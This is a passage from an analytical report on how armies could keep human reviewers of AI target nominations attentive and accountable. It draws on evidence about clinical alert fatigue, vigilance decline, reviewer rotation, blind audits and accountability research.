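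Researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions, as de Jong points out, so the experiments cannot show whether it still works after a thousand nominations. He also expects experts to find it tedious when a system withholds advice they feel able to judge. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva is more hopeful. He told *Communications of the ACM* ("Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think") that professionals in high-stakes fields may put up with friction that would drive consumers away. Medicine, where experts have worked with friction for years, offers a test of both views.

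### Prescribing alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, a patient is allergic to a drug or already takes another that reacts badly with it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode 46% to 96% of such alerts. Staff attribute this to alert fatigue. A nurse interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* said she closed the alert windows without reading them because they interrupted her conversations with patients.

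Experts who checked the records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and found only 7.3% clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. But if 1% of the nominations in a queue are false, friction on every nomination would be justified only 1% of the time, less often than those alerts were.

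Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs after clinicians inappropriately overrode alerts, and all five reported an increase. Similarly, a targeting reviewer who gets used to clicking through pointless stops may also click through a warranted one and approve a strike on a pharmacy.

Alert fatigue could have two causes. People may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it (habituation). *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders about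 recommended care, such as vaccinations.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, three more reminders would cut acceptance by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no significant difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. These results suggest that acceptance fell because of the number of alerts rather than how long they had been in use. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which does not fit this explanation.

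Other evidence does show responses fading with time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. An army would be wise to assume that friction can lose its effect both when there are too many stops and as time passes, but the evidence for limiting the number of stops is stronger than the evidence for regularly changing their appearance.

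People asked for a reason do not always give one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, and that for 37.7% the records contained no reason. Requiring justification for the most serious alerts has shown promise, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found support for its feasibility only in single-site studies. If an army asks for reasons, it should ask for a fact the software can check, such as the date of the image supporting the nomination, rather than accept a phrase like "consistent with pattern of life", which would fit almost any nomination.

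Interruptions can help when they are well timed. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not. But hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that people quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's file, because they had opened it for another reason. On a targeting screen, a question about a clinic next to the proposed target should appear beside the map while the reviewer is examining the target building.

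### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Two randomised trials by the same American researchers suggest how much stronger a block is than a forced answer. Both concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with certain other medicines.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a forced answer in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. When clinicians combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, about half of the 1,963 in the trial got an alert they had to answer, and the rest got an ordinary alert. Clinicians dropped the risky order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the ordinary ones, so requiring an answer had no measurable benefit.

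The second trial, with nearly 2,000 clinicians in Philadelphia, tested a nearly complete block. When a clinician ordered warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, the software refused to process the order. Clinicians could override the block only by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a specific kind of pneumonia, which they did just seven times. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinician, which was already standard practice. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of equivalent cases in the comparison group (Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

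The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because the block also delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The board stopped the trial even though the records showed no infection or blood clot resulting from these delays. It had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the comparison group.

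How serious the treatment delays appear depends on whether they are compared with abandoned orders or with patients. Clinicians abandoned the order after 111 of the 194 blocks. At the comparison group's rate, they would have done so after about 26. That is about 85 extra abandoned orders for four delays, or about 21 for each delay. But the 194 blocks involved only 52 patients. If all four delays were among them, the block delayed treatment for one patient in 13.

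The count of abandoned orders is also a weak measure of judgement, because it includes any order that a clinician did not repeat within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed the drug. A block makes both sound and unsound orders harder to approve, so it may only shift the criterion, in signal detection terms, making clinicians less willing to approve any order without helping them tell sound orders from unsound ones. Responses were best in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

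Delays can cause harm in targeting, as they can when a patient needs antibiotics. A rocket truck may drive away while the reviewer waits for someone to answer the phone. Nominations will also pile up if the second authority cannot clear them as fast as they arrive. A senior officer with no new information may add little, or may waive the check, as US commanders reportedly did with warnings of outdated intelligence before the Minab strike.

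A better block would require new evidence to unlock it, rather than a person of higher rank. For a fixed building, the approve button could stay locked until someone attached an image from the past 30 days, and the software could check the image's date and location. This would help the reviewer spot a false nomination by providing a recent image to check it against. For moving targets, the lock could accept a recent observation from a second sensor, with an emergency override that records who used it and why.

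### Checklists in operating theatres

Surgical teams use a checklist to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that these rates fell even though teams did not complete every item. So some people credited a change in the hospitals' culture instead of the checklist.

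Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared surgical results at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but an effect as large as the one in Haynes's study is very unlikely.

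Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less to gain. Their staff may also have ticked boxes without doing the checks. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that the hospitals had reached the full compliance they reported. Teams that choose to introduce a checklist may use it differently from teams that are required to.

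If an army adds a checklist to its targeting software, completed lists are weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can tick a box marked "imagery is recent" with one click without looking. A field for the number of entrances to the building would take longer to fill in, but the reviewer would have to open an image to do it, and the army could compare the answers with those of other reviewers.

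### Friction only where something looks wrong

Most nominations in an accurate queue do not warrant friction. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In a targeting queue, friction could be triggered by low confidence or by the same signs that could select nominations for second review, such as old imagery or a nearby school or clinic.

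The table compares three rules for a queue of 1,000 nominations, 10 of them false, assuming each stop takes two minutes. The shares of nominations that trigger a stop are invented.

| | Stop every nomination | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid nominations stopped, out of 990 | 990 | 297 | 50 |
| False nominations stopped, out of 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Share of stops with a false nomination | 1% | 2.6% | 9% |
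| Reviewing time added | 33 hours | 10 hours | 1.8 hours |

With the narrow trigger, a reviewer who takes each stop seriously finds a problem at about one stop in 11 instead of one in 100. This gives reviewers more reason to keep checking and more time to do it. However, five of the ten false nominations pass without triggering a stop.

The system does not flag those five errors, and each trigger can miss some cases. A rule about nearby clinics works only if the clinic is on the map, and the same outdated map could lead the software to nominate the clinic as a target. A rule about old data fails if it uses the date when someone last reviewed the file instead of the date of the newest image. A low-confidence rule fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong nomination. None of the three rules would stop the nomination based on the fighter's borrowed phone if the footage were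 new and no clinic stood nearby.

Reviewers may also take the absence of a stop, like the absence of an objection, as a sign that the nomination is safe. Suppose that without any friction they would catch four of the ten false nominations, two of those the narrow trigger stops and two of the rest. If the stops help them catch four in the first group, the total rises to six. But if reviewers relax so much that they catch none of the rest, the total falls back to four, and friction has only moved their attention from one group to the other. De Jong raises a related worry that people who reflect only when a system prompts them may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted.

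An army could reduce this problem by also stopping a few nominations at random, so that reviewers could not rely on the stops to tell them which nominations are suspect and which are safe. For every thousand nominations, stopping 3% of those that the narrow trigger lets through would add 28 stops and take about an hour. Random stops will rarely land on a false nomination, so to measure how reviewers handle the rest of the queue, the army would need to plant seeds that trigger no warning.

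Seeds could also help decide which reviewers get more friction. According to Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's group has built a system that uses probe questions to gauge how much a person relies on AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. A targeting system could do the same for reviewers who approve many seeds, though it would need weeks of results to distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

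Any trial of selective friction should include a group that gets a plain pause with no explanation. A contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog who signs as Jessica proposes using simple interruptions as a baseline for judging more elaborate aids. If reviewers catch as many false nominations with a pause before the label as with an automated warning about image dates, the army does not need to build the warning.

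## Breaks, rotation and pacing of reviewers

A reviewer who checks the first nomination of a shift carefully may approve the eightieth with little scrutiny. The usual remedy is rotation, which can mean giving reviewers breaks within a shift, moving them between reviewing and other work, or replacing the person assigned to a system or area after some weeks or months. Breaks should help if reviewers are tired, and a change of work if they are bored. Replacement should help if long experience with the software has made a reviewer trust it too much, which a short break will not fix.

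### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step each second and report whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

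There are two main explanations for why attention declines during a task. The first is that attention is a limited supply that the task uses up, which implies that busy people should decline fastest. The second, known as underload, is that the task is so monotonous that the mind drifts away from it, which implies that idle people should decline fastest.

Laboratory results support both explanations of the decline in vigilance. The decline is usually steeper when events come faster, as the exhaustion account predicts. But Mackworth could reduce or prevent it with a telephone call or by telling people how well they were doing, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Neither gives people a rest, so exhaustion cannot be the whole explanation. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a stern briefing from a commander may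 not be enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity (d′) or adopt a stricter criterion. The review reports that a stricter criterion is often found, while the loss of sensitivity is disputed. One proposed reason for the stricter criterion is that people at first expect too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A reviewer who did this would approve more doubtful nominations as the shift went on, even without being tired.

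### Testing the 20-minute limit at airports

Under European Union rules, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a Swiss security research newsletter, quotes the rule. Screeners either rest or move to another post, such as searching bags by hand. Buser reports that the limit probably comes from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's, not from research on luggage. She and her colleagues tested the limit in a laboratory and then at an airport.

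In a laboratory study, 71 professional screeners searched X-ray images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the others without breaks. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the breaks made no difference to performance. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, though CASRA gives low averages for both groups (1.7 without breaks and 1.4 with them, on a five-point scale). Each screener did the task only twice, several weeks apart, and knew it was a test.

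The airport study lasted 18 weeks. In a quiet room away from the checkpoint, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group chose to work for 35 minutes on average and found 85.5% of the test images inserted by threat image projection, compared with 85.7% in the second group. With so few people, the study could have missed a difference of about four percentage points.

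Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell only when screeners were handling many bags a minute. The published model implies that the hit rate dropped from about 87% early in a session to about 81% late in it when the workload was one standard deviation above average. Only 15% of the images came at a workload that high. At another airport, Meuter and Lacherez had found that screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of test images at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

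A decline that appears only under a high workload is the opposite of what underload predicts. Exhaustion does not fit well either, because tired people should slow down, but these screeners sped up and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and her colleagues favour Rubinstein's 2020 proposal that people save effort by looking more briefly and flagging less. If that is right, limiting the number of nominations per hour may protect reviewers' accuracy better than a fixed break.

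The airport study has two weaknesses as a test of rotation. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the data for the last minutes of the longest sessions came from people who felt able to continue. Screeners in both groups either rested or changed posts between sessions, so the results do not separate the effect of a break from the effect of a different task.

Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An army might therefore improve detection more by choosing its reviewers well than by timing their breaks.

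### Two readers working in opposite orders

In British breast screening, the two people who read each mammogram usually work through a batch in the same order. If both tire towards the end, they may miss the same cancers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested the simple remedy of having one of them read the batch in reverse. A computer at each of 46 English centres randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

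The opposite order made no significant difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped the opposite order would help readers find five more cancers per 10,000 women, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only four.

Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman's mammograms as in the first, so there was no lapse to correct. The share of women they recalled for further tests did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6% over 40 cases. But a batch of that size takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the sessions may have been too short for a decline in detection to show.

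Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the trial's data to examine sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours' work for most readers. They also counted cancers that screening had missed but that were found within three years. Over the course of 200 cases, the share of cancers found did not fall significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The researchers recommend letting readers work uninterrupted for as long as they choose.

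The data do not rule out a moderate decline in detection. The study estimates that the odds of finding a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. That compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases and about 8% over 200, where the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found a fall of 5% over the first 100 cases. The results from the two countries may therefore be closer than they seem, with readers in both becoming somewhat stricter about what they flag.

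A break partly reversed this shift. Readers came back more willing to recall women, which mainly produced more false alarms. In Norway, after 100 cases, readers made ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women and found 0.2 fewer cancers, so they avoided 50 false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. If breaks reversed the shift in the same proportion in a targeting queue, reviewers would reject 50 more valid nominations for each extra false one they caught. The breaks would be worthwhile only for a commander who considered approving a false nomination at least 50 times as bad as rejecting a valid one.

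An army with two reviewers per nomination has little reason to copy the reversed order. Copying it would also slow the queue, because no nomination could clear both reviews until each reviewer was halfway through the batch.

### Watching for a signal or deciding case by case

How much of this applies to targeting depends on what kind of task the review is.

| Task | Time per item | Share that are signals | When the person must respond | Change over a session |
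|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 1 second | 1% | Only to a signal | Detection falls by about 10% in half an hour |
| Airport X-rays | About 4 seconds | About 2% (test images) | To every bag | Detection falls only under a high workload |
| Mammograms | About 70 seconds | 1% | To every case | No significant fall in detection over 200 cases |
| AI target nominations | Seconds to hours | Usually unknown | To every nomination | Unknown |

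The clock's double jump is over in a second, while a mammogram, like a luggage image, stays on the screen until the reader decides. Rarity does not explain the difference in results, since about one item in a hundred was a signal in both the clock test and the mammograms. A target nomination also normally stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so an army has no good reason to expect a steep decline after half an hour or to adopt the airports' 20-minute limit.

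This would change if commanders let nominations go forward automatically unless someone objected within, say, two minutes. The reviewer would then have to respond only when something was wrong, and a moment's inattention would count as approval. Review would become a vigilance task like Mackworth's, for which the evidence of a decline in performance is much stronger.

None of these studies gave people a machine's recommendation to approve or reject. The screeners and radiologists were looking for the rare item themselves, while a targeting reviewer starts from a label that is usually right. A catch rate can also be poor without declining, as it may be for a reviewer who has spent five seconds on each nomination since the start of the shift.

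Complacency of this kind could build up over months, and only the airport study ran for close to that long. Its long-session group detected slightly more test images as the weeks went by. But the airport kept planting test images and telling screeners whether they had found them, feedback that reviewers of AI nominations mostly don't get.

### Busy hours and quiet nights

The simplest way to control the pace is to let reviewers call up the next nomination when they are ready. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when events arrive at irregular intervals, probably because they cannot rest between them. A reviewer who calls up each nomination always knows when the next one will come.

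Limiting how many nominations a reviewer may take each hour delays decisions when the software produces more than the limit allows. If 20 nominations arrive each hour and a single reviewer may take only 12, a backlog of 48 will form in six hours, and the last nomination in it will wait another four hours. The queue should therefore put mobile targets first, and the army should call in more reviewers when a backlog forms instead of lifting the limit.

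Reviewers may get bored on a quiet night. Drone operators face an extreme version of this problem, since they may watch an empty road for hours with nothing to decide. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list operating military drones among the tasks in which laboratory experiments have found that detection declines over time. A 2015 study by Arrabito and colleagues, cited by Buser, found that a rest break could improve performance in monitoring tasks. A reviewer who gets three nominations an hour also has long empty stretches, but has to make a decision on each nomination. A bored reviewer may make that decision while partly thinking about something else, as in the letter-search experiment, where minds wandered more when targets were rare.

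When reviewers have had little to do, it would make more sense to give them related work than more rest. They could find newer images for old files or build a target file by hand, which would also preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. Reviewers should do this work between nominations, not during them, because complacency appears most clearly when people have several tasks at once.

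### Replacing the reviewer

None of these studies shows whether new reviewers trust the software less than experienced ones, which is the argument for replacing reviewers every few months. A new reviewer has not seen the software be right 3,000 times, but trust may form much sooner. In the spacecraft experiment, some students accepted a wrong diagnosis after only 5 or 20 correct ones, and the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser just because it was described as extensively tested. A new reviewer who hears from colleagues that the software is nearly always right may trust it from the first day.

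Newcomers also know less. A reviewer who has covered a town for six months may know which warehouse belongs to a bakery and which street holds a market on Fridays. The table uses signal detection theory to compare the two effects. It assumes that 1% of nominations are false, that reviewers treat missing a false nomination as ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one, and that a newcomer has a d′ of 1.5 instead of 2. The overtrusting reviewers believe that only 0.2% of nominations are false.

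| Reviewer | Catch rate with realistic trust | Catch rate with too much trust |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced (d′ of 2) | 44% | 17% |
| New (d′ of 1.5) | 22% | 3% |

In an example with invented figures, replacing a veteran who overtrusts the software with a newcomer who views it realistically raises the catch rate only from 17% to 22%. If the newcomer has already come to trust the software as much as the veteran does, the catch rate falls to 3%. This suggests that telling experienced reviewers the software's true error rate could achieve more than replacing them, if they believe it.

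Information can also get lost each time one reviewer takes over from another. Suppose the day reviewer doubts that the house is a weapons store and requests a new image. If the night reviewer does not learn of the request, they may approve the nomination an hour before the image arrives. Knowledge can also disappear over years, as the analyst's warning about the Minab school reportedly did. The software could reduce these losses by attaching open questions to the nomination and blocking approval until someone has answered them. Reviewers should also finish their current nomination before taking a break.

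All three kinds of rotation need more trained people. If reviewers rest for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work, it takes three people to keep two seats filled. If they rest for ten minutes after every 40, it takes five to fill four. Moving reviewers to other useful work requires fewer extra people overall, since their time is not lost. The extra staffing needed for replacement depends on how long a new reviewer takes to learn an area. If it takes four weeks, replacing reviewers every six months means each seat is held by a learner about 15% of the time. Replacing them every two months raises that to nearly half.

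An army that already plants false nominations could test whether replacing reviewers is worthwhile. It would choose at random which reviewers to move and when, then give newcomers and long-serving reviewers the same false nominations. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60% would take about 390 false nominations per group. Ten reviewers per group, each seeing four a day, would get through that many in about ten days, but the trial would need to run longer because individual reviewers differ. The army should repeat the comparison after a month, because newcomers may be suspicious at first and become less so before they have learned the area.

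## Audits, feedback and accountability for reviewers

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that the army invented. An audit examines their decisions on real nominations, so it can also uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. It can use records that the software keeps automatically, and it need not delay any approval. Its main weakness is that nobody knows the right answer for most real nominations.

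### What the software's records show

An auditor could start with four records:

| Record | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a careless reviewer could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Four seconds on a house | The reviewer knows the site well | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| Evidence opened | Only the first image | The first image settled the question | Click through every image |
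| Share rejected | No rejections all week | No false nominations all week | Reject a few at random |
| Reasons given | The same sentence each time | The targets were alike | Vary the wording |

These records can show that a reviewer skipped a check, but not that the reviewer paid attention. Someone who approved a house as a target without opening any image did not check the images. Someone who opened them all may still have taken in nothing, like the students in the spacecraft experiment who viewed the readings that exposed an error and could not recall them. The records still have some value. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl et al., 2023) found that people in a hiring experiment who checked more of the data behind an AI system's recommendations chose more suitable applicants, although this may be because careful people tend to do both.

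The share of nominations a reviewer rejects is the easiest record to misread. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of its nominations. A reviewer who rejects 1% at random has the same rejection rate but catches only about one of the 100 false nominations in every 10,000. Even a long run without a rejection doesn't prove complacency, since a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of approving 300 nominations in a row.

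The figure becomes useful when the army has a separate estimate of the software's accuracy, because

catch rate ≤ share of nominations rejected / share of nominations that are false

If tests show that 10% of nominations are false and a reviewer rejects 1% of all nominations, the reviewer catches at most a tenth of the false ones.

### Reviewing a sample again, blind

Someone has to review approvals again to find out whether they were right. The army would draw a random sample of past decisions and restore each file to how it looked at the time, leaving out the software's label and the first reviewer's name and decision. A second analyst would identify the site without a time limit. If the two analysts disagreed, a third would decide, using any newer information.

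Hiding the label matters even when the second analyst is an expert, because an analyst who can see "weapons store" on the file may repeat the error the audit is meant to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

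An audit should judge whether the reviewer was careful separately from whether the decision turned out to be right. Approving a strike on a house because of a phone that later proved to be borrowed was a mistake, but a careful reviewer would have made it too. Approving a strike on a building with a pharmacy sign in the third image was careless, even if fighters are later found to have kept rockets in the basement. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the file restored to what the reviewer saw at the time.

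The audit sample should include rejected recommendations so that wrongful rejections can be found. Rejected buildings are usually left standing, so analysts can keep watching them. The army could also audit approvals of fixed targets before the strike, which might prevent a mistaken attack as well as record the error.

Disagreement between the two analysts is a poor measure of error on its own. If three of 300 approvals are real errors and the second analyst wrongly rejects 5% of the valid nominations, there will be about 15 false alarms. Without the third analyst to resolve disagreements, the first would appear to have made many more mistakes than he or she did.

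### How many approvals an audit needs

If an audit of n randomly chosen approvals finds no errors, the army can be 95% confident that the error rate among all approvals is below about 3/n. With 300 approvals, the limit is about 1%. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If a share p of all approvals is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

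| Error rate the army wants to rule out | Approvals needed, with no errors found | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.5% or more | 600 | 50 hours |
| 0.2% or more | 1,500 | 125 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 250 hours |

How much a clean audit shows about a reviewer depends on how accurate the software is. If the software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything has only about a 5% chance of getting through an audit of 300 approvals without an error, so a clean result is good evidence that the reviewer is catching some mistakes. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 74%, and a clean result is weak evidence.

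Requiring an audit with no errors would also fail many careful reviewers. If the software is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of the false nominations would cut the error rate among approvals to about 0.2%. An audit of 300 of those approvals would still find at least one error about 45% of the time. To distinguish that reviewer from one who catches nothing, the army could audit 630 approvals and allow up to two errors. The careful reviewer would then pass about 87% of the time, and the one who catches nothing about 5%. Each reviewer's audit would take more than 50 hours.

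Ten seeded errors would distinguish the same two reviewers much faster, since one would catch about eight and the other none. Audits work better for a whole team or system, because its approvals accumulate quickly.

The rule of three also assumes that the second look finds every error. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 20% of false nominations and both miss the same 12%, so the second finds only 40% of the errors the first let through. An audit of 300 that found no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 2.5%. The audit would not reveal the borrowed phone, however large the sample, because nothing in the restored file shows it.

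An army can find more errors in the same auditing hours by sampling risky approvals more heavily. Suppose 0.2% of approvals are wrong, and half of the errors are among the tenth of approvals with the oldest images. An audit of 300 approvals from that tenth would contain about three errors, compared with 0.6 in a random sample of the same size. The army would still need to audit some random cases, because the other half of the errors are outside that tenth.

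Telling reviewers that 300 approvals contained no errors could teach them that approving is always safe, much as hearing "correct" after every genuine document does. It would be more useful to show them the few disputed files, including doubtful nominations they were right to reject.

### When nobody knows what the target was

A strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether the target was valid. Secondary explosions suggest that a building held weapons, but their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't. If the target was a person, the army may never learn whether he was a fighter. The enemy usually controls the ground and may have reasons to lie about who died.

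A missile that hits the wrong house can also count as a success, because the people assessing the damage may check only whether it hit the intended building. Such errors tend to be discovered when many civilians die or when journalists investigate. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to Just Security. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake about three weeks later. If an army counts only the errors it has admitted, its reviewers will seem more accurate than they are.

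### The missing review of the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab shows that even a notorious error can go without a full review. The US military assesses a strike's effects in three stages. According to Cohen, writing for CNN in July 2026, it completed the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened. CNN's sources said that commanders would almost always order the third stage immediately after a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had done so by early July.

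The Defense Department replied that "the investigation is ongoing". A US official told CNN that a separate internal investigation, announced in March, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have. An officer from outside Central Command led the internal investigation and submitted its findings in April. The official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

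Partial accounts of the findings have since appeared. Citing officials involved in the investigation, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported in September that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its account needs independent confirmation. The number of deaths is also disputed. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, while Airwars has identified 157 people. President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

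The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see this material. That deprived the reviewers who approved targets in Iran of feedback. CNN's sources said the material could have helped commanders who were still launching attacks avoid mistakes.

### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors

An army can make reviewers explain their decisions even when it can't reliably tell which decisions were correct. Whether this makes reviewers check more carefully depends on what they are held accountable for.

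Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how people behave without such pressure. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid that occasionally gave wrong instructions. Those students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They guessed that the aid was right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its overall reliability cannot explain why they followed it.

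In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested several kinds of accountability in a similar simulation. People who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for response speed or for a separate tracking task brought no such improvement. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites the successful kinds as a remedy for automation bias. An army that judges its reviewers by nominations processed per hour is holding them accountable for speed, which didn't reduce errors in the simulation.

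Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but that could reflect differences in personality. Pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little, and the same could be true of experienced targeting officers.

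A study closer to targeting gave a more positive result. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many more reasons to check it than a good targeting system does.

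Merely telling people they are responsible may achieve nothing. Kupfer and colleagues told some participants in the hiring experiment about their responsibility for the decision and others about possible system errors. Only the warning about errors led people to check more. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain what one did. A sign above the screen reading "you are responsible for this decision" creates only responsibility.

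Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Reviewers should therefore know at the start of a shift that they will have to explain a few randomly chosen decisions. They should not have to explain them to a commander who obviously wants more targets, because reviewers could satisfy that commander by approving everything.

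Having to explain decisions slows people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a study of 40 people working with an AI partner on a resource-management task, those who expected to justify their strategy took more time. Nobody knows how long such effects last, since most of the experiments were short. Weekly interviews might sustain the effect, or they might become routine.

### Why the Army and Navy relied on similar machines differently

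An organisation can encourage people to defer to a system without telling them to. A 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify aircraft and missiles, recommend a target for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. The Army and Navy taught their crews to use these functions differently.

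In 2002, the Army's guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics faulted the Army's training for rote drills that did not exercise judgement. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, but the operator confirmed a wrong identification.

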